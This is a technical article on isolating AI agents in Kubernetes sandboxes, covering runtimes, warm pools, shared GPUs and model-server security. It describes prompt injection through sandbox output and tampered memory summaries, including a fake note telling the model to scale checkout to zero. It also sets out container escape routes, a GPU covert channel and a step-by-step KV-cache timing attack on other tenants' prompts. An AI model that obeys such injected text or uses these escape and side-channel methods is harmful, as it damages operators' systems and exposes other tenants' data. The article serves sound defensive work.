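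The paper compares Agyn with four other platforms on seven features. Agyn has all seven, and none of the others gets full marks on more than two. The features and marks are the paper's own, and one symbol covers both "partial support" and "unknown". Claude Managed Agents gets that symbol for credential isolation, although Anthropic describes using a vault and a proxy to isolate credentials. The paper has no attack tests or performance measurements.

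### One Job per investigation

A team also has to decide how long a sandbox lasts. When investigations still shared a long-running pod, Kale's team had to recover the whole process if one of them timed out waiting for the model. The team then switched to a separate Kubernetes Job for each investigation, according to InfoQ. A Job is an object that runs a pod until its task ends. The sequence is:

1. A user requests an investigation through an API.
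2. The back end validates the request, gives it an ID and stores its details.
3. The back end creates a Job with that ID, temporary credentials and resource limits.
4. The agent queries its data sources and streams intermediate results over a message bus.
5. The final results go to a database, and the user interface displays them.
6. The Job ends, and Kubernetes keeps its status for an hour before deleting it.

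In the example configuration, Kubernetes stops the Job at the 15-minute limit, even if a slow but legitimate investigation is still running. Two other settings stop Kubernetes from restarting a failed container or creating a replacement pod. Preventing both is a sensible default for an agent that can make changes, because a replacement would start without information about what the failed one had done and might repeat a repair. Where a retry made sense, the team used a Job-level policy that distinguishes temporary failures from final ones.

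Kale reports four benefits:

- **Resource isolation:** a large investigation can't take memory from a simple one.
- **Failure isolation:** running out of memory ends one investigation and leaves the rest alone.
- **Clean state:** every Job starts from a fresh image, without old context or temporary files.
- **A separate audit trail:** each Job has its own logs, start and end times, and resource figures.

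Clean state helps most against an attacker, who loses control of the container when the Job ends. But the malicious log line is still in the log store, and the model may read it during the next investigation. A Job also keeps the harness and the credentials together in one container while it runs.

Red Hat warns that an agent with permission to create Jobs can create arbitrary workloads. Kale's team avoids this problem by having the back end create the Jobs, and the team's example roles don't let the agent create anything.

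### How often to start a new sandbox

A team could go further and start a new sandbox for every tool call. According to InfoQ, a Job typically takes 2 to 5 seconds to start, a simple investigation uses 4 to 8 model calls, and a complex one uses 15 to 30. For the table, we assume one tool call per model call and 3 seconds to start each sandbox.

| | Simple task, 90 seconds | Complex task, 15 minutes |
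|---|---|---|
| One sandbox per task | Adds 2–5 seconds (2–6%) | Adds 2–5 seconds (under 1%) |
| One sandbox per tool call | Adds 12–24 seconds (13–27%) | Adds 45–90 seconds (5–10%) |

The wait matters most for short tasks with many calls. Thirty calls at 3 seconds each add 90 seconds, which would double the length of a 90-second task. Starting sandboxes in advance shortens the wait, but idle sandboxes cost money.

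Starting a new sandbox for each call also discards the files from the previous call. This doesn't matter for a single calculation, but an agent that clones a repository, edits it and runs the tests would have to copy its files into each new sandbox. One sandbox per task seems a sensible default, with a fresh one whenever the agent moves on to another user's data.

### Whether a shared agent needs a sandbox

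Octopus Deploy, which makes deployment software, argues in a 2026 post that the word "sandbox" means little for many production agents. It agrees that a sandbox benefits local agents, which people set up on their own machines with broad access to files and networks. But it argues that in shared agents, which a company builds and deploys for a specific task, the model only turns one string into another, so there is very little to contain until it calls a tool. The tools are typical web services, which companies already have policies and practices for securing.

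This is right for narrow tools with fixed operations. If an agent can only look up an order's status by its number, it has no generated code to confine. OpenAI's *Architecture* page describes a setup in which the agent has no execution environment and the harness calls remote tools directly.

The argument fails when a tool accepts code. A service that runs any Python script the model sends is still a web service, but its developers can't know what the script will do. Login checks and permissions on the service don't confine the script once it starts. Octopus Deploy lists running untrusted scripts as the extreme case of a sandbox, and some of the products it cites are designed to run generated code.

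A tool with one fixed operation can also do damage if it accepts harmful arguments, as the shop's scaling tool does when it accepts zero copies. A sandbox wouldn't prevent the checkout outage, because the damage happens outside it. An admission rule would prevent it, and Octopus Deploy could fairly call that an existing practice. But someone has to work out which arguments are dangerous and write a rule for each.

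### Where the split leaks

Even with the harness outside the sandbox, the sandbox's output goes into the model's context, so an attacker who controls the sandbox can still influence the model's tool calls. Suppose the sandbox has no credentials or network access, so the attacker's script can't reach the API server. The script can still print a note, supposedly from the operations team, that says to scale checkout to zero. The harness passes the note to the model as the script's output, and the model may then send the request through the scaling tool, which has the credentials.

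Shared storage also connects sandboxes that are otherwise separate. Agents that share one of OpenAI's self-hosted environments can use the same files and credentials, so OpenAI advises separating environments by user or workload. A file that one sandbox writes to mounted storage is also available to the next sandbox that mounts it. OpenAI recommends mounting only the inputs an agent needs and reviewing the agent's files before moving them out.

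Many sandboxes also outlast the work that first needed them:

- OpenAI sends keep-alive signals to its connected hosted sandboxes even between turns, and can delete one only after an hour without signals or activity.
- Agyn stops an idle pod after five minutes by default, but attaches the same storage to the next one.
- The Sandbox object in Red Hat's Kubernetes product is a long-running pod with persistent storage, whereas a Job ends with its task.
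- LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers sandboxes that keep files, packages and repositories across conversations, and suggests time limits or periodic resets.

A persistent environment avoids repeated setup, but it also preserves anything an attacker has changed. A modified package could run again days later, in a conversation that contains no malicious text.

OpenAI's development kit has an optional memory feature that summarises each session into files in the sandbox's workspace. If the team preserves those files, the harness adds a summary from them to the model's context at the start of later runs. An attacker who edits that summary once could influence every later run that uses it. A read-only mode stops a run from generating new memories, but the agent would still read a summary that an attacker had already changed.

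## Isolation runtimes for code written by a model

Moving the harness and the credentials out of a sandbox limits what an attacker finds there, but the attacker may still break out and reach the node. How hard it is to break out depends mostly on the isolation runtime, the software that starts a container and controls how much of the host's kernel the container can access. The usual runtime on Kubernetes has every container share the host's kernel. gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker each put another kernel between the container and the host's kernel.

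### One system call in four runtimes

Suppose the shop's agent has written its script to count errors. The script makes a system call to open a log file in its workspace.

In an ordinary container, a program's call to open a file goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel applies the container's system-call filter, looks up the path among the files the container can see, checks permissions and returns a handle to the file. Because the kernel is shared, one exploitable bug in a permitted call may let code escape the container. A flaw in the container runtime can also allow an escape. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) describes a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that usually starts containers, that could give a container access to the host's files.

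gVisor is a kernel written as an ordinary program. This program, the Sentry, intercepts the script's call and does the kernel's work itself, with its own tables of files and processes. When the Sentry needs something from the host, such as data from a disk, it makes its own system calls, and a filter restricts it to a short list of them. An attacker therefore needs a bug in the Sentry and then another in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can reach. Moore and Zenla don't consider this equal to a virtual machine, because the host kernel is still shared.

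Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod, with its own Linux kernel. The script's system call goes to this guest kernel, which can handle much of the work without involving the host. When the guest kernel needs a disk, a network card or a shared folder, it sends a request to a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates those devices. The virtual machine runs on KVM, the part of Linux that lets the host's kernel act as a hypervisor. An attacker who breaks the guest kernel controls one pod, and needs another flaw, in the monitor, a device or KVM, to reach the node.

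Kata runs each pod in its own virtual machine, so the pod's containers share a guest kernel. Kata would protect the node from Agyn's tool servers, for example, but it wouldn't strengthen the boundary between those servers.

Firecracker is also a virtual machine monitor that uses KVM. The script's call takes much the same route as in Kata, but Firecracker emulates only a few devices, so a hostile guest has less host code to attack. Kubernetes users can combine the two by running Kata with Firecracker as its monitor, and a guide from Coproduct, a small open-source project, describes how to install this setup.

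Moore and Zenla object that KVM belongs to the Linux kernel, so Kata and Firecracker still have to trust the host's kernel. They work for Edera, which sells an alternative based on Xen, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware underneath Linux. In Edera's system, each pod gets its own kernel, and a privileged zone manages the other zones.

| Runtime | Kernel that handles the call | What the container shares with the host | What has to fail before code gets out |
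|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The whole host kernel | The kernel, the runtime or the container's configuration |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The host kernel, through a short list of calls | The Sentry, then the host kernel |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel for each pod | KVM, the monitor and its devices | Usually the guest kernel, then the monitor, a device or KVM |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel | KVM, the monitor and a few devices | The same as for Kata, with less device code to attack |
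| Edera | A guest kernel for each pod | Xen and the privileged zone | Usually the guest kernel, then Xen or the privileged zone |

The last column covers attacks on the software but not configuration mistakes. If a team mounts a host directory into a Kata pod, code in the pod can access that directory without exploiting a bug.

Moore and Zenla examined seven container escape vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that Edera would have stopped all of them. But they chose flaws in Linux containers and left out those specific to other isolation techniques. An attacker on Edera would look for a flaw in Xen or the privileged zone, and the seven cases don't show how often such flaws occur.

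### What stronger isolation costs

Moore and Zenla also compared the runtimes' speed on one eight-core server. Docker, a common tool for running containers, represents the ordinary container here. The Edera figures are for the mode that doesn't need virtualisation support from the processor.

| Test | Docker | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker | Edera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s | 1.12 s |
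| Checking prime numbers, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 | 360 |
| Serving web requests with nginx | 15 ms | 220 ms | Close to Edera | Not stated | 18 ms |

Checking prime numbers rarely involves the kernel, so gVisor and Kata matched Docker's speed. Firecracker ran at half that speed, probably because the software that connected it to containers used the four virtual processors inefficiently. A web server makes system calls constantly, and in that test gVisor took about 15 times as long as Docker. Researchers reported on gVisor's overhead at the HotCloud workshop in 2019, but those figures are too old to be a good guide to current versions.

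A third test compiled the Linux kernel, which combines calculation with a lot of file access. Edera was 5% slower than Docker, and Moore and Zenla describe it as 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Kata's result on prime numbers would therefore be a poor guide to its speed when an agent builds software.

These are a vendor's tests of its own product and its competitors' products. Compared with Docker on ordinary Linux, as in the table, Edera adds about 550 milliseconds to start-up time. The paper's summary gives the increase as 740 milliseconds because it compares Edera with Docker running on Edera's hypervisor, where Docker starts in 381 milliseconds.

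Three papers from 2026 have figures closer to what agents do:

- *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs agents under gVisor on Kubernetes.
- *Airlock* (2026) tests its own sandboxing system with the agent OpenClaw.
- *Sandlock* (2026) proposes confining agents' code with access controls that any Linux program can apply to itself, without a container or a second kernel.

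| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Caging the Agents* | Opening a TCP connection under gVisor | 2–5 ms longer |
| *Caging the Agents* | Reading files in sequence under gVisor | 20–40% overhead |
| *Airlock* | Average local tool call | 1.28 s, up from 1.04 s |
| *Sandlock* | Requests to a Redis database in Docker | About 76% of the throughput without a container |

Even an ordinary container slowed Redis down, at least on the laptop-class processor in that test. Under Sandlock, Redis ran almost as fast as it did unconfined, but code under Sandlock still uses the host's kernel.

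For most agents, waiting for the model takes much longer than these delays. Model calls took over 70% of the total time in Airlock's tests, with or without Airlock. In the healthcare deployment, a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so an extra few milliseconds per connection made no practical difference. Airlock added 0.24 seconds to the average tool call, so a 15-minute investigation with 30 tool calls would take about 7 seconds longer, an increase of under 1%. The overhead ranged from nothing for disk-heavy tasks to 39% for network-heavy ones. A team whose agents compile code or process large files should measure its own workload.

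None of these results includes the memory each idle sandbox occupies. Moore and Zenla measured how fast programs could read and write memory, not how much the runtimes used. Memory use limits how many sandboxes fit on a node, and a virtual machine has to hold a second kernel in memory. Edera reduces this overhead by letting zones share read-only copies of the kernel.

Vendors report faster start-up times for their hosted services. Docker says its cloud sandboxes, which are small virtual machines, start in the "low hundreds of milliseconds" (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026). Google claims its gVisor service provides 300 sandboxes per second with a delay of under a second (InfoQ, 2026). Neither figure is comparable with Moore and Zenla's, because a hosted service can prepare sandboxes before anyone asks for them.

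Even after a sandbox has started, a script may have to wait for its libraries and data to load. *Readie* (2026) shortens this wait by saving the memory of a process that has already loaded them and starting new sandboxes from the saved copy. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both start-up time and total running time. But Readie uses container-level isolation, so its sandboxes don't have their own kernels.

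### The Agent Sandbox project

A runtime confines one container or pod. A platform with many agents also has to create, assign, pause and delete sandboxes. Kubernetes' standard objects don't fit this well. A Deployment manages interchangeable copies of a program, whereas each agent needs one workspace with its own files, and most workspaces are idle most of the time. The Kubernetes project says a team could combine existing objects for each agent, but managing them at scale would be "an operational nightmare".

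Google announced Agent Sandbox in November 2025 as a project of the Kubernetes group responsible for application workloads. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* says the aim is a standard way to request sandboxes, whichever runtime confines them. The project adds four kinds of object to a cluster, and they work together like this:

1. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate, which sets the container image, resource limits and security settings.
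2. The administrator creates a SandboxWarmPool that refers to the template. The project's controller then starts a number of Sandboxes in advance. Each Sandbox is a single pod with a stable host name, and it can have storage that survives restarts.
3. When an agent needs to run code, the platform creates a SandboxClaim that names the pool.
4. The controller assigns a ready Sandbox to the claim and starts another to refill the pool.
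5. The controller can suspend the Sandbox while it is idle, resume it later, and delete it at a scheduled time.

None of these objects isolates the code. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation describes the project as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata. A pod selects its runtime with the runtimeClassName field, which refers to a RuntimeClass, a Kubernetes object naming a runtime installed on the nodes. If the template leaves out this field, the node normally uses its default runtime, and the Sandbox object contains an ordinary container.

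An admission rule can catch this mistake. The Kubernetes documentation includes one that rejects any Sandbox whose runtime class isn't gVisor. The rule checks only the runtime class field, so someone still has to make sure that the name refers to a working gVisor installation on the node.

In late November 2026, the project's documentation gave 1.0.2 as the release to install. The programming interface was still labelled v1beta1, which means its fields may change. Kubernetes' *Announcing Agent Sandbox v0.5.0rc1!* had earlier told users to install that test version in a clean environment, because it couldn't migrate existing alpha objects to beta. That version also changed claims to name a warm pool instead of a template. Older examples may therefore need editing, including the one by Podala Narasimha discussed below.

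The same release fixed several security problems in the project. A tenant could override labels that the controller relied on and hijack a sandbox. The controller could also adopt pods, services and storage that it didn't own, a flaw listed as critical in the release notes. An attacker could exploit such bugs without breaking gVisor or Kata. The controller decides who gets which sandbox, so a team has to trust it as well as the runtime and keep both up to date.

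### How large a warm pool should be

A warm pool keeps pods running in advance, so a request doesn't have to wait for a new one to start. Starting a pod takes about a second according to Kubernetes, and Kale's team reported 2 to 5 seconds for a Job. The pool needs at least as many pods as the request rate multiplied by the time it takes to start a replacement.

Suppose a platform receives 20 requests per second and a new sandbox takes 3 seconds to start. Each request removes one sandbox from the pool, and the controller immediately starts a replacement. During those 3 seconds, another 60 requests arrive. The pool therefore needs about 60 sandboxes before any margin:

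20 requests per second × 3 seconds = 60 sandboxes

A pool of exactly 60 would be enough only if requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. If they arrive independently, the number in a 3-second period has a standard deviation of about 8, the square root of 60. With a pool of 80, fewer than 1% of requests would then have to wait. But requests from agents often aren't independent. A failure in the shop's database might set off alerts in ten services at once, and each alert might start an agent. A team should therefore size the pool from the worst bursts in its own records.

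The number of sandboxes needed depends on the runtime. Based only on Moore and Zenla's start-up times, a platform receiving 20 requests per second would need about 14 sandboxes with gVisor and 38 with Kata. The real numbers would be higher because Kubernetes also has to choose a node, attach storage and connect the network.

Idle sandboxes take up capacity. Podala Narasimha's example limits each sandbox to one processor and 1 GiB of memory without setting a smaller reservation, so Kubernetes reserves the full amount. A pool of 60 would reserve 60 processors and 60 GiB of memory before running any code. A lower reservation would save money, but sandboxes could then compete for resources when many become busy at once.

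Sandboxes that agents have already claimed may cost more than the pool. Ibryam (2026), in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents*, says that an interactive agent can be idle for up to 95% of its session. At that rate, if 1,000 sessions each had a pod, only about 50 would be working at a given moment.

Agent Substrate, another Google project, saves an idle session as a snapshot and gives its worker pod to a different agent. The session can later resume on another worker. Faye (2026) reported from KubeCon, in *Google retools Kubernetes for agentic workloads*, that Google was donating the project to the CNCF. Reusing workers should save a lot of memory, but one user's session may follow another's in the same pod. Anything the first session leaves behind could reach the second, so isolation also depends on the cleanup between them. Google Cloud also offers snapshots for suspending idle sandboxes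 on its Kubernetes service.

### A hardened sandbox, field by field

Podala Narasimha gives a specification for a sandbox that runs generated code. The table explains its settings.

| Setting | What it does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName: gvisor` | Runs the pod under gVisor | A script attacking the host's kernel directly |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Leaves the Kubernetes token out of the pod | A script using the token to call the API server |
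| `runAsNonRoot: true` | Refuses to start a container as root | A script starting with administrator powers inside the container |
| `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` | Applies the runtime's standard system-call filter | Use of risky calls that few programs need |
| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Stops a process from gaining more privileges than its parent | A script using a program in the image to become root |
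| `capabilities: drop ALL` | Removes every separate root permission | Changes to the network setup, file ownership and similar settings |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | Makes the image's files read-only | A script replacing a program or library that later code will run |
| Image named by digest | Fixes the exact contents of the image | Someone changing the image behind a familiar name |
| Limits on processor, memory and disk | Caps what the container can use | One script starving the others on the node |
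| Scratch volume at `/workspace`, 512 MiB | Provides temporary space that Kubernetes deletes with the pod | Files surviving into the next pod |

Several settings deliberately overlap. For example, the missing token still limits an attacker who gets past the Sentry. Running as an ordinary user also makes the runtime harder to attack. Under Kata, root in the guest can often access the virtual devices directly, whereas an ordinary user would usually have to compromise the guest kernel first.

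The settings for root, privilege escalation, capabilities and the system-call filter also meet requirements of the restricted Pod Security Standard. That standard doesn't require a second kernel, a read-only file system or removal of the token, so a pod can pass the strictest built-in check and still hold credentials for the API server.

The specification has gaps that a team must fill elsewhere. It doesn't limit network traffic, so Podala Narasimha puts sandboxes in a separate namespace with no outside access and no role bindings. It also doesn't set a deletion time, although Agent Sandbox supports one. If the platform fails to delete the sandbox, an attacker's process can keep running in it.

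Everything in the workspace is writable, including configuration files in a repository the agent clones. An attacker's script could add a command to one of these files, and a developer's tools might run it after the agent's changes reach the shared repository. The sandbox can't prevent this because the command runs on another machine. A team can mount the files read-only or reject changes to them when the work leaves the sandbox.

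### Managed services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

A team that uses a managed Kubernetes service may not have to install a runtime itself. Podala Narasimha compared the three largest providers using their documentation as of late 2026.

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime supplied by the provider | None | Kata | gVisor |
| How to select it | Install gVisor or Kata, then define a RuntimeClass | `kata-vm-isolation` | `gvisor` |
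| Agent Sandbox | Open-source version, which the team runs | Open-source version, with an example for Kata | Managed add-on with warm pools and claims |
| Main condition | The team maintains the runtime | The nodes must use Azure Linux | The team has to accept gVisor's compatibility and speed |

Google offers the most complete service, a managed version of Agent Sandbox that also blocks network traffic by default. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) announced its general release in May 2026. Microsoft provides a stronger kind of boundary, a virtual machine for each pod, but the team using it has to run the controller that creates and assigns sandboxes.

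On EKS, the team also has to install security updates for the runtime, because a flaw in gVisor or Kata may let code reach the node. Most cloud machines are already virtual machines, and Kata with KVM can run in one only if the provider passes through the processor's virtualisation features. Otherwise the team needs to rent a whole physical machine. Moore and Zenla put the cheapest one on Amazon at over $4 an hour in early 2025, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine. gVisor and Edera can run without the virtualisation features.

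The comparison covers only Kubernetes services, not hosted sandboxes such as Docker's, which run a team's agents on the vendor's machines. Hosted sandboxes save the team from maintaining a runtime, but the code and data leave its cluster.

### How much isolation is enough

People who build virtual-machine runtimes think agents need them. Superuser, a publication about open infrastructure, reported on an April 2026 panel with Kata co-founder Xu Wang, Google's Janet Kuo, and two NVIDIA employees. Wang argued that nobody can vouch for code that a model writes, so a platform should treat it like a stranger's code on a public cloud. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA, who sits on Kata's architecture committee, would sandbox every workload that its operator doesn't completely trust, whether or not an agent is involved.

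Moore and Zenla also want stronger isolation for all containers. They say many companies reserve it for a few critical applications because of its cost, which leaves the rest exposed to container escapes. Docker, which made containers popular, now sells virtual-machine sandboxes for agents. Its president, Mark Cavage, says containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". All of these people work on the products they recommend, and they offer no figures on how often agents' code escapes from containers.

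NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, has different priorities. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls:

- Block network connections except to approved destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the agent's workspace.
- Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.

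Based on its experience of prompt injection attacks, the Red Team recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one. An attacker who can connect to any website can upload secrets or take remote control of the sandbox without a kernel bug. An attacker who can write to a shell's start-up file can add a command that runs outside the sandbox when the user next opens a terminal.

The two sides are partly discussing different situations. NVIDIA's guidance is mainly about coding agents on developers' machines, where the keys and configuration files an attacker wants are often already within the agent's reach. The panel was discussing clusters where several customers or teams share nodes. A well-designed sandbox there may contain nothing worth stealing, so an attacker would need the code to reach the node and the other pods on it.

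Kuo said that agents need strict sandboxing if they run generated code, use a shell or interact with the network, but that an ordinary container may be fine for one that only summarises text. This seems right, provided the summarising agent has no tool that accepts code.

gVisor's developers don't claim that their runtime is enough. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture", because an attacker may find an exploitable service on the network and never need to break the kernel. This supports NVIDIA's order of priorities. A Kata pod with unrestricted internet access and a database password is an easy target, despite its separate kernel.

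But file and network limits also depend on the kernel. In an ordinary container, the host kernel enforces the read-only file system, and the node usually enforces the network policy. An attacker who takes over that kernel can turn both off. A second kernel makes the takeover harder, so it helps protect the file and network limits, which NVIDIA ranks above it.

The shop's team should first remove credentials from the sandbox and restrict its network access and writable files, since an attacker can exploit these without any special skill. If the sandbox shares a node with checkout or another team's services, the team should also run it under gVisor or Kata. The measured delays are small compared with the time spent waiting for a model, so speed is a weak reason not to use these runtimes, except for agents that compile code or handle many files. If the node runs only one team's disposable sandboxes,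 an ordinary container is easier to justify, because a script that escaped could reach much less. It could still try to use the kubelet's permissions to reach other nodes.

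## Shared GPUs, model servers and trust in the cloud operator

A second kernel confines the code an agent runs, but the model that directs the agent usually runs elsewhere. A model server is a program that loads a model onto one or more GPUs and answers requests from many agents. A team that runs its own model server instead of sending prompts to an outside provider has to protect the server, its GPUs and the files it loads. If the team rents its machines, it also has to decide how far to trust the company that owns them.

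### The model server as its own trust zone

Agents send the model server the text they are working from, which can include logs, customer records and source code. The server may handle several tenants' requests at once, and it keeps some of their data in GPU memory afterwards. An attacker who took over the server could read every tenant's prompts and write the replies. Agents act through tool calls in those replies, so the attacker could also choose the actions of every agent that uses the server. The server should therefore be a separate trust zone, with the agents outside it.

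vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, needs other software to protect that boundary. An administrator can require an API key, but according to vLLM's *Security* page, the key covers only certain paths. Without a key, a caller can still get replies from the model through `/invocations`, pause the server for everyone, or use `/update_weights` to change the model itself. A Kubernetes network policy can't tell these requests from ordinary prompts, because they arrive at the same address and port. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that passes on only the paths an administrator has listed.

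The same page describes several other weaknesses:

- When a model runs across several machines, they exchange data unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. The team has to put them on an isolated network.
- If a prompt includes a link to an image, the server may fetch it. A caller can link to an internal address instead, such as the cloud service that gives machines their credentials. An agent that can reach only the model server might use this to get around its own network limits, unless an administrator restricts the domains and turns off redirects.
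- vLLM loads files from its cache directory without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run code. Anyone who can write to that directory may be able to take over the server.
- One request can ask for up to 16,384 replies by default. vLLM suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

### Ways of sharing a GPU

A pod that requests a GPU normally gets a whole one. Small models leave much of it idle, so administrators often let several pods share a GPU.

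With time-slicing, programs take turns on the GPU. The administrator can tell Kubernetes to count one GPU as four, for example, so that four pods can share it. The GPU gives equal time to each process, not to each pod, so a tenant can get a larger share by starting more processes. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025), the pods have no memory or fault isolation. According to *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025), faults are isolated because each process has its own context, the GPU's record of a program's memory and state. Perhaps both are right about different faults. A bad memory access might end one process, while an error that forces the GPU to reset would end them all. Teams whose tenants don't trust each other should assume that the pods have no memory or fault isolation.

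NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several processes on one GPU at the same time, so less of it sits idle. In current versions, each process has its own address space, but NVIDIA says all the processes share one GPU context. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that a fatal fault in one process can destroy the context and end all the others. For this reason, *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. A malicious tenant could presumably cause such a fault on purpose.

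Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some NVIDIA GPUs into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each has its own processors, cache and memory, but administrators can choose from only a few fixed sizes. *Flex-MIG* (2025) treats MIG as a tool for small and medium models and excludes jobs that already fill a GPU, such as large language models. Tenants using a large model are therefore more likely to share the model server than the GPU underneath it.

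Passthrough gives a virtual machine direct access to a whole GPU, bypassing the host's operating system. A hardware component called the IOMMU translates the memory addresses the GPU uses, so the hypervisor can restrict the GPU to that virtual machine's memory.

| Method | Memory | Faults | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | No isolation | Sources disagree | Equal time per process, no guaranteed share per pod |
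| MPS | Separate address spaces, shared physical memory and cache | One fatal fault can end every process | Processes compete for memory and cache |
| MIG | Separate memory and cache | Separate | A fixed share for each partition |
| Passthrough | One virtual machine has the whole GPU | Separate | Close to native speed |

MIG isolates workloads more strongly than time-slicing and can also be faster. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing in a test with speech models. Microsoft recommends MIG for production on its Kubernetes service and time-slicing for experiments.

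### A leak between hardware partitions

MIG partitions still share some hardware and a driver. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. When the GPU has read a section of the processor's memory 256 times, the driver moves that section to the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters track these reads, and all partitions share a limited pool of them.

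An attacker can read a section 254 times, wait, and then read it twice more. If the driver doesn't then move the section, another tenant's activity has probably displaced the counter. The driver also responds more slowly when it is busy with other tenants, so the attacker can look for their activity by timing how long the driver takes to move a section.

The researchers used the driver's delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with roughly 90% accuracy or better. They also estimated how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they didn't recover any text. Two cooperating programs could send each other about 8,500 bits per second across partitions. At that speed, a program without network access could pass a 40-character key to a neighbour in about 0.04 seconds.

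NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is reasonable for a tenant worried about the privacy of its prompts, but weaker for a team that relies on a partition to keep stolen data inside a pod. Even then, the attacker would need code on both sides of the partition, on the same GPU.

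### Drivers and device plug-ins

A container that uses a GPU also depends on the GPU's driver, which runs partly in the host's kernel. Alex Zenla of Edera told LinuxInsider that many GPU drivers are large and have full kernel privileges, so a single bug can expose all of the host kernel's memory. Her company sells GPU isolation, but NVIDIA has also published security notices about flaws in its drivers. Other notices describe flaws in the toolkit that connects containers to GPUs, including some that could let a container reach the host.

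Kubernetes also needs a device plug-in on each GPU node to report the available GPUs to the kubelet and help assign them to pods. The plug-in mounts one of the kubelet's directories from the host, and the restricted Pod Security Standard forbids such mounts. A team therefore has to trust the plug-in about as much as other software that manages the node.

MIG doesn't reduce this risk, because containers in different partitions use the same driver. With passthrough, the driver runs in the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits it still has to escape the virtual machine. Most scripts that an agent writes don't need a GPU, so the simplest precaution is to keep sandboxes off GPU nodes, where generated code could reach the driver.

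### How a prompt cache reveals text

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. It stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache. These results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* page explains how the server finds matching text. It divides prompts into blocks and identifies each full block by a hash of its tokens and of the previous block's hash. In an example with four tokens per block, a new prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one. The server reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, because the third block matches only in part.

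Cached text makes the first token arrive much sooner. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured a delay with cached text of 22% of the delay without it, for a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. An attacker can use this difference to test guesses about another tenant's prompt. Suppose two companies' support agents use the same server, and their prompts start with a known template followed by a customer's name:

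1. The victim's agent sends a prompt, and the server caches it.
2. The attacker sends the template with a guessed name and times the first token.
3. If the guess is wrong, the server reuses only the template. If it is right, the server reuses the name too, and the first token arrives sooner.
4. The attacker adds the correct name to the known text and starts guessing what comes next.

The attacker needs only ordinary access to the server. On vLLM, a guess has to complete a block before it can match, which should make long unknown passages harder to recover. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists published attacks that needed about 113 to 306 requests per token. At those rates, recovering 20 tokens would take roughly 2,300 to 6,100 requests.

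*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three published attacks on servers without defences. One attack, which guesses the next token from a list of 467 candidates, succeeded 92% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model but 6% of the time against a 1.8-billion-parameter one. Larger models take longer to process uncached text, so the timing difference between cached and uncached text is easier to see. A busy server would probably give a noisier signal.

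### What separate caches cost

A server can prevent these attacks by never reusing one tenant's cached text for another. In vLLM, each request can include a salt, a value that goes into the first block's hash, and only requests with the same salt share cached blocks. The proxy in front of the server should set the salt, because an attacker who could choose it might copy another tenant's.

vLLM says the salt provides protection "without compromising performance". Adding the salt costs almost nothing, but the server then has to process text again for each tenant, and two research groups measured a clear cost.

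| Source | Model | Effect of separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | First token takes 2.3–8.9% longer |
| Chu and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | First token takes 8.3–38.9% longer |
| Yan and Zhang | DeepSeek-14B | Median time to first token rises by 44–46% |
| Yan and Zhang | Llama-3-8B | Throughput levels off at about 14 requests per second, while a shared cache sustains about 1.6 times as much |

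The workload probably matters more than model size, which can't explain the difference between the 13- and 14-billion-parameter results. Yan and Zhang simulated 500 users sending public prompts, so each user had little earlier text of their own to reuse. In multi-turn chats that Chu and colleagues examined, 31% of text was reusable within a user's own requests and 9% across users. In task prompts, the figures were 0% and 63%.

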